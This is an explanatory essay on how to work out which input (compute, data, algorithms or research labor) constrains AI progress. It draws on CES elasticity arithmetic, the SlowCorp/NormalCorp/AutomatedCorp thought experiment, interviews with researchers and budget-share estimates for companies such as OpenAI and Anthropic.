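# How to tell which input actually constrains AI progress

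## What it means for an input to constrain progress

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI systems from computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms, and the labor of researchers and engineers. People call one of these inputs a bottleneck when they think that more of it would speed progress and that more of the others would do little. Forecasters look for the bottleneck because it limits how fast AI can improve, especially now that AI systems carry out a growing part of AI research. Regulators look for it because a cap on chips, for instance, slows progress only to the extent that progress depends on chips.

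Well-informed people name different bottlenecks, often for the same companies. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, told an interviewer that AI lacks ideas more than compute, as CTech reported in *Ilya Sutskever*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the bottleneck has changed over time. According to the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻, in *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, OpenAI first ran short of research ideas, then of compute, then for a while of high-quality data, and compute remains its core limit even after six months of research breakthroughs. Forethought, a research organization, concluded more narrowly from the interviews behind *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* that the bottleneck is compute for running experiments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the case for data.

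Anthropic is the clearest example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's internal records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot check the claim about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis. Three weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in the company's research compute accounts for much of the speed-up, which lowers the share due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half.

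Some of these people disagree about facts, but many are answering different questions. Seeing which question each has in mind requires a picture of how AI companies produce progress.

### The training stage and the research stage

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) splits AI production into two linked stages. In the training stage, a company turns three inputs into capability, meaning how well a model performs. Training compute (T) is the computation spent on the run that produces a released model. Data (D) is what the model learns from. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is how little training compute the company needs to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles if a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. A rise in A is called algorithmic progress. By one measure in the paper, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model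 GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

In the research stage, the company raises A using three inputs. Research labor (L) is the work of thinking up, coding and judging experiments. Experiment compute (E) is used for trial runs that test research ideas. Inference compute (K) runs finished AI models, here the ones that act as researchers. Within research labor, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research proper, which means deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results. AI now does some of both, so inference compute in effect supplies research labor. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday.

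In symbols, writing Ȧ for the improvement in A over a short period:

C = f(A × T, D)

Ȧ = g(L, E, K, C, A)

Capability (C) is an output of the training stage and an input to the research stage, because better models are better at research. A also appears on the right-hand side of its own equation, because the methods a company already has affect how hard the next one is to find, usually making it harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from web data, which a developer can benefit from only once.

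Algorithms are the output of the research stage and an input to the training stage. Someone who says that algorithms limit progress is naming an input to training, but the algorithms may well be limited by experiment compute. So a person who says "algorithms" and a person who says "compute" can both be right about the same company.

Analysts using the same data can attribute either roughly 58% or 79% of AI progress to compute, depending on whether they count the compute used in experiments that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold, the product A × T, often called effective compute, grows 13.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where the product becomes a sum, training compute accounts for ln 4.5 / ln 13.5, or 58%, of that growth,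 and algorithms account for the other 42%. If experiment compute and research labor contributed equally to the algorithmic part, experiment compute accounts for another 21 points, which brings compute's total share to 79%.

The word "compute" similarly covers several uses, including final training runs, experiments, and inference for AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A rule limiting the size of training runs would therefore affect a small part of such a company's chips, while a rule limiting its total stock of chips would affect the research stage most. Inference for AI researchers probably used little compute in 2024 but has since grown fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference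 had grown 100-fold in six months.

Data is separate from algorithms in the equations above, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better algorithms and better data together as "software progress". By that measure, a shortage of good data would look like a slowdown in software.

The product A × T is an approximation. It treats a doubling of algorithmic efficiency and a doubling of training compute as interchangeable, which fails when a company relies on scale-dependent algorithmic changes, whose benefit grows with the compute used. As evidence of such changes, Cunningham and colleagues cite progress in pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, which ran at about 1.5x a year in small runs and 2.5x a year at the frontier. When a new algorithm's benefit depends on scale, part of the credit belongs to compute, and there is no clean way to divide it.

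### Measuring how much an input matters

The natural measure of an input's importance is its output elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For output Y and input X, the elasticity is ∂log Y / ∂log X. If it equals 0.5, 1% more of the input raises output by about 0.5%, and doubling the input multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, provided the elasticity stays constant.

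The constraint usually does change along the way, and how quickly depends on whether other inputs can replace the scarce one. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how much users shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimizes its costs will raise the number of chips per researcher by about 5% when σ = 0.5 and by about 20% when σ = 2. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. When σ is infinite they are perfect substitutes, which replace each other at a constant rate.

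Two further terms concern money. An input's cost share is the fraction of a budget spent on it, or its price times its quantity divided by total spending. Its shadow price is what one more unit would be worth to someone who cannot simply buy it: the extra output from that unit, ∂Y/∂X, times the value of output. A company that can rent chips freely will go on renting until the last chip is worth just what it costs, so the shadow price and the market price coincide. A company that must wait a year for its data center has no such option. Its researchers may value an extra hour on a chip at several times the rental rate, and the size of the gap measures how badly the shortage hurts. (Under conditions that such a company fails to meet, an input's cost share also equals its output elasticity, which is why analysts study budgets.)

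### Ten times the labor on the same chips

Suppose AI agents multiply a company's research labor by ten while its experiment compute stays the same. How much faster does algorithmic progress go? Economists would usually reach for a CES function, a formula that combines inputs with one constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to exactly this case. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads:

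Y = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress. The exponent ρ is related to σ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is how *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI and jobs in developing economies, defines σ. Suppose that E and L both start at 1, so that Y = 1, and that L then rises to 10.

With perfect complements, output equals the smaller of the two inputs. Here that is min(1, 10) = 1, so the new labor does not increase output.

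With σ = 0.7, ρ is −0.3/0.7 = −0.429, so a tenfold increase in labor gives a labor term of 10^ρ = 0.373. The average of 1 and 0.373 is 0.686, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −2.33 shows that output rises by a factor of 2.41. Further increases in labor help less and less, with a hundredfold increase raising output by a factor of 3.7 and a thousandfold increase by 4.5. As labor grows, its term approaches zero, so the factor cannot exceed (½)^(−2.33) = 5.04.

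With σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = E^½ × L^½. Output is √10 ≈ 3.16 and has no ceiling. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, their contributions add, so output is ½ + 5 = 5.5.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10x labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Elasticity to compute, after the increase | Elasticity to labor, after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
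| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 5.5 | none | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Arguments about AI often use 0.7 because Oberfield and Raval estimated that elasticity of substitution for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Their later range for the United States is 0.5 to 0.7, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 5. (Forethought gets about 6 because it rounds ρ to −0.4.) None of this evidence concerns AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and estimated an elasticity of either 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how they counted compute.

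Ordinary data can reveal little about σ. Doubling labor raises output 1.38x if σ = 0.7 and 1.41x if σ = 1. Hardly any real measurement of research output could distinguish these two results, even though adding labor alone can raise output at most 5x in the first case and without limit in the second. Forethought points out that estimates of σ often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and that forecasts of automated research then extrapolate them across several orders of magnitude.

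The result also depends on the equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models. If labor has a weight of one third and σ stays at 0.7, tenfold labor yields only 1.7x, with a ceiling of 2.6x.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse, to infer from an observed speed-up how much labor must have increased. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If overall capability growth doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than 2x, since it supplies only part of the growth. She settles on 2x to 3x. Under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor must have risen by 4x to 9x. A METR researcher had guessed in July,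 in a note on Anthropic's researchers (METR, 2026), that speeding up research and development as a whole by 2x would take about a 3.5x speed-up of the researchers. That fits an exponent on labor of 0.55, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99, and 0.55 is also the value in a model that Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. So "AI doubled progress" and "AI made researchers nine times as productive" may describe the same event, with the first measured in overall progress and the second in labor.

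A formula with a single variable L for labor also leaves unclear what "ten times the labor" means, because it doesn't distinguish the number of researchers from their speed or ability. Cotra pictures researchers who live through ten days for each day that passes outside, rather than each researcher as a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one. Tadepalli objects to headcounts because, if only the total mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds that implausible.

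### When there is such a thing as "the" bottleneck

The elasticity columns in the table show that "the binding constraint" is not always the only input that limits output. With σ = 0.7 and ten times the labor, 1% more compute raises output by 0.73%, while 1% more labor raises it by 0.27%. Doubling compute would raise output from 2.4 to 3.9, while doubling labor instead would raise it to 2.8.

One input can matter while the other is irrelevant only if σ is close to zero. With equal weights, the ratio of labor's elasticity to compute's is (L/E)^ρ. At σ = 0.1, where ρ is −9, a twofold surplus of labor makes compute 2^9 = 512 times as influential as labor. At σ = 0.7, labor would have to be 215 times as abundant as at the start before compute became even ten times as influential. Anyone who says without qualification that a company is bottlenecked on compute is therefore assuming something about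 σ, usually without mentioning it. If the inputs are perfect complements and in balance, more of either one alone does nothing, so neither is the single bottleneck.

It makes more sense to treat "binding constraint" as a matter of degree. The binding constraint is the input for which a 1% increase would speed progress most, for a stated actor, output and time span. There is almost always one, but its elasticity may be only slightly higher than the next input's, so a claim about it should report both. The binding constraint need not be the best input to buy. If 1% more compute costs three times as much as 1% more labor, a company with elasticities of 0.73 for compute and 0.27 for labor gets slightly more progress from a dollar spent on labor.

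### What to settle before choosing a method

Before looking for the binding constraint, researchers need to specify whose progress they mean, how they measure it, which other inputs they hold fixed, and over what time span. They can then run an ablation, which removes or reverts one component and measures how much performance drops. They can also look for a natural experiment, an event that changes one input for reasons unrelated to the outcome they study, such as a fire at a chip factory. A third option is to fit a formula like the one above to spending data. A method is validated if it has recovered an answer known independently, or if someone later tested its prediction and found that it held.

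The input that constrains one company can differ from the one that constrains the world. In May 2026 the world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the leading developers used less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore get more compute for a few years by taking a larger share of what exists, but the industry as a whole can get more only by building it.

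The binding constraint may depend on which capabilities are measured. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with optimizing algorithms and other work that is easy to check, from broad ones, which earn money across the economy. AI could speed up the narrow kind, with experiment compute as the binding constraint, while a lack of data might hold back the broad kind. Authors also use terms differently. Tadepalli calls efficiency (AI research output per unit of compute) the binding constraint on a self-sustaining acceleration. He estimates its return at 1.07, against 3.45 for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do), and a return must exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue. His model includes only inference compute, and he says it does not cover shortages of training or experiment compute, so his result neither supports nor contradicts concerns about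 those shortages.

The choice of what to hold fixed can determine whether an input counts as a constraint, before anyone looks at the evidence. The strongest case for data as a bottleneck is that, with today's algorithms, automating every job would take millions of recorded examples of each. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts this but argues that AI researchers would first invent algorithms that need less data. Data therefore constrains progress if algorithms are held fixed, and constrains it less if they can improve. The same ambiguity applies to experiment compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so a fixed stock of chips does not mean a fixed number of experiments. It may still mean a fixed number of experiments close in size to the largest training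 runs, and people disagree about whether those are the ones that matter. The dispute over Anthropic is partly of this type. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers speed up has every reason to buy more research compute to match, so the observed acceleration reflects both the faster researchers and the added compute.

Which input constrains progress can depend on the time span. In the first weeks, the company with ten times the labor has the same chips and works the same way as before. If σ is 0.7 in this period, progress runs at 2.4x its old pace, and compute, with an elasticity of 0.73, is the binding constraint. The company then learns to use its new labor by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early, and planning each more carefully. Forethought draws here on a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones, that inputs which are hard to substitute in the short run become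 easier to substitute once people invent production methods to suit the new mix. If σ rises to 1, progress reaches 3.2x its old pace and the two elasticities are equal, so neither input binds more. How long that takes is an open question. Forethought suspects that fast AI researchers could reorganize in days or weeks, but Jones had in mind economies that adjust over much longer periods.

After a year or two the company can also buy chips. With ten times the compute and ten times the labor, the formula gives 10x, and whatever limits the purchase of chips becomes the next candidate. That limit is probably not money at first, since Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's building program as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Money may become the limit later, because Epoch AI expects continued scaling to require an economic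 transformation once the leading developers have taken up the compute that others now use. As ideas get harder to find, the company also needs labor or compute that keeps growing just to hold the faster pace, and Cotra raises her estimate of Anthropic's labor speed-up to about 10x for that reason.

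## Asking what would happen if an input were scarce

The easiest way to estimate how much an input matters is to imagine cutting it by a stated factor, with the other inputs held fixed, and estimate how much progress would slow. The elasticity is the logarithm of the fraction of pace that remains divided by the logarithm of the fraction of the input that remains. If a research manager thinks her team would keep 65% of its pace on half its compute, her estimate implies an elasticity to compute of ln 0.65 / ln 0.5, or 0.62, over that range.

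She should then estimate how much faster the team would go with twice the compute. If the elasticity were constant, the answer would be 1.54x, the inverse of her earlier 0.65x. Suppose she says 1.2x. Both answers can be right, because an input that complements the others has less influence as it becomes abundant. But under a CES function with constant returns to scale, the two answers are consistent only if σ is about 0.3, which implies that her team can hardly replace compute with anything else. If that seems too strong to her, she has to change one of the answers.

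For a stricter check, she imagines that the team already has the doubled compute and then loses half of it. This returns the team to its original compute, so its pace must fall to 1/1.2, or 83%, of the faster pace. If she says 65% here too, she has contradicted herself.

Holding the other inputs fixed is harder once a company automates its research, because its chips then run both the experiments and the researchers. In a company with human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute slows algorithmic progress by √5, or 2.2x, under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function. If the researchers are AI systems, the same cut also removes four fifths of them. Suppose that effective research labor grows only as the square root of their number, since researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. The exponent on compute is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and progress slows by 5^0.75, or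 3.3x.

### A slow company, a normal one and an automated one

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) applied the procedure with very large factors in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They were arguing with people who expect that research at an AI company would speed up only modestly if AI systems did all of it, because experiments would still need chips. They described three companies with the same total compute. The last row of the table follows from the others.

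| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a frontier AI company | like today's companies after rapid hiring | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
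| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp is a guess at a future frontier company, and its 10 million chips are half the world's total in May 2026. AutomatedCorp is the same company during one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and so do 50 years of work. To those researchers, the chips seem to run 50 times slower, so the table lists only 200,000 chips for AutomatedCorp.

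SlowCorp would presumably get little done. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most about a tenth of its year. They note that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, because each multiplies the available time by about 50 and improves the staff. The step to AutomatedCorp also adds far more people. If the first step is worth 10x, the second should be worth at least roughly 10x too, and their best guess is 20x. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why losing labor would slow progress so much more than adding labor would speed it up.

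If the multiplier exceeds 20x, they find it hard to avoid concluding that one year would bring at least three ordinary years of overall AI progress, even as ideas get harder to find.

The staff numbers are meant to make the two steps comparable. Adding people to a project helps less and less, so SlowCorp's staff is cut only fivefold while AutomatedCorp's is raised fiftyfold. These changes have about equal effects if the effect of headcount scales with an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, because 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. The comparison also assumes that the AI researchers differ enough that they don't all have the same ideas.

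The comparison is still somewhat lopsided, as they acknowledge. A week is awkwardly short for human work because people lose so much of it to starting up and switching tasks. The best few researchers may also matter more than the median one. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp gets many researchers who are no better than the best at today's companies.

### The step that a skeptic can refuse

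The argument works only if adding labor would speed up progress about as much as removing it would slow progress down. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm with a sensible amount of water for its land, which would lose most of its crop with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. If NormalCorp already has about the right number of researchers for its chips, adding more may likewise help little, even if having far fewer would slow it greatly.

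Leaving quality aside, each step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies labor by about 160, with 50 times the time and about 3.2 times the effective staff. In a CES formula with equal weights and σ = 1, SlowCorp is 12.6x slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 12.6x faster. At σ = 0.7, SlowCorp is 41x slower and AutomatedCorp is only 3.9x faster. So a skeptic can agree that SlowCorp is hopeless, and even think it worse off than Greenblatt does, while expecting less than a fourfold gain from automation.

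Greenblatt and Lifland reply that there is no reason to treat today's mix of labor and compute as the balanced one. The compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and progress continued throughout. Companies also cannot simply pay more to get much faster employees, so their spending need not have balanced the two inputs.

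They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher, and who have as much compute as we do. To these aliens, a human company would be what an automated company is to us. If the aliens reasoned that more labor could hardly help because their inputs were in balance, they would be wrong about human companies, and we could be wrong about automated companies in the same way.

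The estimated gain from automation depends heavily on where the formula puts the point of balance between labor and compute. With σ fixed at 0.7, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp gives a gain of only 1.2x if the two balance at SlowCorp's mix, but 41x if they balance at AutomatedCorp's mix. Predicting how much automation would help therefore requires knowing both σ and how near today's companies are to balance. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone could know how near they are with confidence without experiments that vary the labor. Their argument is therefore a good reason for skeptics to widen their range, but a weak reason for anyone to settle on 20x.

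### Objections from organization, waiting and scale

Readers of the essay objected that much of SlowCorp's trouble comes from bad organization. Nobody today knows how to use 625,000 chips per researcher, because the field developed its habits with far fewer. If researchers had always been few and chips plentiful, people would have built training runs that finish in a day and automated the search for good settings. They would probably also have turned earlier to models that use more compute when answering. SlowCorp would still be slow in that world, but less slow than a company suddenly put in those conditions.

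Bad habits can only slow AutomatedCorp down, as they do SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp's researchers have 50 years to fix them. So the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that grew up under scarcity, and it is hard to have any intuition about how such a company would do. I think this objection is right as far as it goes.

 It takes away the main reason for confidence in the 10x figure and leaves open whether the true one is higher or lower.

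Another objection is that some steps take the same time however fast people think. A training run can last weeks, and a researcher who needs its result before choosing the next experiment has to wait. Suppose such waits take up a tenth of a project and researchers become 50 times faster. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/50, or 0.118, of its former time, a speed-up of 8.5x. Slowing researchers 50-fold from their original speed would make the project take 45 times as long. Researchers working 50 times faster could alone speed up the project 20x only if waits took up no more than about 3% of it.

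Greenblatt and Lifland concede part of this. In their table, AutomatedCorp could spend five years on one training run with 50,000 chips, but the real company would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the computation can be split efficiently across that many chips. Defenders of a large speed-up can answer that researchers with so much time could plan other work during the waits, run shorter experiments and stop bad ones early.

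The answer depends on whether small experiments predict what happens at large scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave two examples where they may not. Generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing images, may fail at small scale but work with more compute. Training on human feedback may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

If only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, the reply about AlexNet is also weaker. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute on its final run has enough for about ten runs of that size in total. If its chips and its largest run both grow tenfold, the number is still ten. So compute could have grown by seven orders of magnitude while the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changed. But Greenblatt and Lifland expect better algorithms to reduce the compute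 needed to match earlier frontier models. They suggest that AutomatedCorp could train a model of roughly GPT-4's level in a week on 100 chips.

### What AI researchers answered

Forethought put a question of this type to five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewers asked each of them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced every employee, with the same skills and 30 times the speed, which amounts to 900 times the labor. Compute for experiments and training would go on growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate chips. The researchers first said how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone. They then said how long it would take to make the progress that would normally need 3, 10 or 30 years. Some chose other periods. Dividing the normal time by the shortened time gives these speed-ups:

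| Researcher | Own past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x over 3 years' progress, 2–2.5x over 10, 3x over 30 |
| 2 | 2–10x | 3.3x over 5 |
| 3 | 8–11x, perhaps much more | 20x over 60 |
| 4 | 10x | 10x over 3, 2.5–3.3x over 10 |
| 5 | no figure | 3x over 3, 5–10x over 10 |

Forethought summarized the five researchers' answers as 2 to 20 times faster, though Researcher 1 went as low as 1.5 times. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade over longer periods, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

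Much of the spread seems to come from disagreement about small experiments. Asked how much time a company would save on experiments by running them at smaller scale wherever possible, Researcher 1 said 5%, Researcher 5 said 15% to 20%, Researcher 3 said 10x, and Researcher 4 thought it would speed things up massively.

These figures describe overall progress, which partly comes from growth in training compute that the extra labor does not affect. If training compute supplies 58% of normal progress, as in the previous section's calculation, an overall speed-up of s requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of (s − 0.58)/0.42. The lowest answer, 1.5x, becomes 2.2x, and the highest, 20x, becomes 46x. With 900 times the labor, the equal-weight CES formula gives 4.5x in the pessimistic case (σ = 0.7) and 30x in the optimistic case (σ = 1). The five answers range from below the first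 to above the second, so they do not help in choosing between the two cases.

The interviewers asked only about the effects of extra labor. If they had also asked the same people what a company with a tenth of its researchers would achieve, they could have checked whose answers were consistent. Their script may also have raised the numbers slightly, because whenever a researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether the extra labor could get around it.

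Two other interview studies asked about automation without specifying how much of any input to add or remove. For one of them, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI. Three of them raised compute as an obstacle because companies might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and scaling rather than for running AI agents. These three were worried about inference compute, while Forethought's respondents were talking about compute for experiments, so counting them together would mix two different bottlenecks.

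Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. One researcher at a frontier company named human time as a key constraint, but expected this to change once models could judge their own answers. Counts like these show which bottlenecks come to mind but give little information about their size, because a researcher who thinks a shortage of compute might slow a company by 5% and one who thinks it would stop progress altogether each count as one mention.

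*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, with 410 complete responses from AI researchers in the United States in 2022. Asked what they would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled, about half of respondents (52%) said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. When rating what had made their most significant project succeed, 90% called talent very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

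These answers are weaker evidence that labor is the binding constraint than they seem, because two thirds of the respondents worked in universities and the heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough. The answers probably fit the typical AI researcher of 2022 but not a frontier company. Respondents to the budget question were also choosing the best input to buy, which need not be the binding constraint.

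Gelles and colleagues also describe a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed progress by 50% or more. The survey had no matching question about data or talent, so nobody can use it to rank the inputs.

### Twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both

Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor or, cheaper still, surveying managers. The survey would ask how much more progress a manager's team would make with (A) twice the researchers and the same compute, (B) twice the compute and the same researchers, and (C) twice as much of both.

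Comparing A × B with C shows whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents α and β, doubling labor multiplies progress by 2^α, doubling compute multiplies it by 2^β, and doubling both multiplies it by 2^(α+β), which is A × B. If C is larger than A × B, each input makes the other more useful and they are complements. If C is smaller, they are substitutes. Fitting a CES function to the three answers, with returns to scale set by C, also yields a value for σ. Here are four managers with invented answers:

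| Manager | A: twice the researchers | B: twice the compute | C: both | A × B | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.3x | 2.0x | 1.56 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.25x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.63 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5x | 1.4x | 2.0x | 2.10 | 1.7 |

Managers 1 and 2 give the same answers about each input alone, so a survey needs C to tell them apart. Manager 1 expects doubling both inputs to double the team's progress, so the small gains from A and B must mean that a shortage of each input limits the gains from adding the other. Manager 2 expects less than double the progress from doubling both, perhaps because larger teams duplicate work, so the small gains mostly reflect diminishing returns to size.

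Managers 2 and 3 differ by only five percentage points on a single answer, but that changes the result from complements to substitutes. As with ordinary data, a doubling is too small a change to tell σ = 0.7 from σ = 1. Asking about a tenfold increase would help, because A × B would then be 5.8 at σ = 0.7 and 10 at σ = 1, assuming equal weights and constant returns. But few managers have seen their own team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same, so most would be guessing.

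The question also needs a time limit, because a team that has had a year to reorganize will use new chips better than one that got them yesterday. For example, METR (2025), in its work on forecasting the impacts of AI acceleration, measures the gap between two models by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Managers could answer the question for three months and again for two years, and the difference would show how fast they expect their teams to adjust.

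### Checking the answers against events

Nobody appears to have compared an answer to any of these questions with what later happened. Forethought's scenario can't be tested yet, because no company has had 900 times its former labor. The managers' answers could be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, so many teams probably see their compute double within months. A company could record its managers' answers and later compare them with the results, although it would have to allow for everything else that changed in the meantime.

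Experts' answers to similar questions can depend heavily on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task. Researchers asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance gave a combined answer 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. The combined date was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations. Forethought used one wording with five people, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than its range of 2x to 20x.

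People may also misjudge the speed-up they already have. METR (2026) surveyed workers who estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and who expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that workers' perceived gains differed from their measured gains. A first look at respondents' published work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. If managers overrate extra research labor in the same way, their answers to A will be too high, and so will the σ calculated from them, which would make compute look easier to replace than it is.

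## Reading spending, prices and workarounds

A company's budget is stronger evidence than a manager's answer to a hypothetical question because it records choices the company has already paid for. If OpenAI spends more on chips than on researchers, it presumably expects more from the chips. Economists formalize this inference to calculate output elasticities from a budget. The method works when a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, but in 2026 few AI companies could buy chips that way.

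### From a budget to elasticities

Suppose that a company wants to reach some level of research effort, R, as cheaply as possible. One more dollar spent on input i, at price p_i, buys 1/p_i units, and each unit adds ∂R/∂X_i to research effort. If a dollar adds more when it goes to chips than when it goes to researchers, the company can shift money from researchers to chips and get more research for the same total. It gains from shifting until the last dollar adds the same amount everywhere. Writing that common amount as 1/μ gives:

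∂R/∂X_i = p_i / μ

Multiplying both sides by X_i/R turns the left side into the elasticity of research effort to input i:

ε_i = p_i X_i / (μR)

Since μR is the same for every input, the company spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity. If research effort also has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles R, the elasticities add up to 1. Then μR equals total spending, and each elasticity equals the input's cost share. Without constant returns, the cost shares still give the ratios between elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues treat constant returns as a harmless assumption because R is only an index, and a separate parameter captures how much algorithmic progress a rise in R brings.

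*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the rule to OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Labor's share is 0.7/1.7, or 41%, and compute's is 59%. If the elasticities stayed constant, doubling research compute would multiply research effort by 2^0.59, or 1.5, and doubling the staff would multiply it by 1.33.

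Compute would then be the binding constraint on OpenAI's research, though not by much, and an extra dollar spent on compute would add no more than one spent on labor. One percent more compute costs $10 million and adds 0.59%, while one percent more labor costs $7 million and adds 0.41%, so both add about 0.06% per million dollars. The rule guarantees this result because it assumes that the company has already bought the right amount of everything, so a cost share cannot reveal a shortage.

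It also describes only small changes. The shares supply the weights in a CES formula but not σ. Estimating σ requires evidence on how companies respond when relative prices change.

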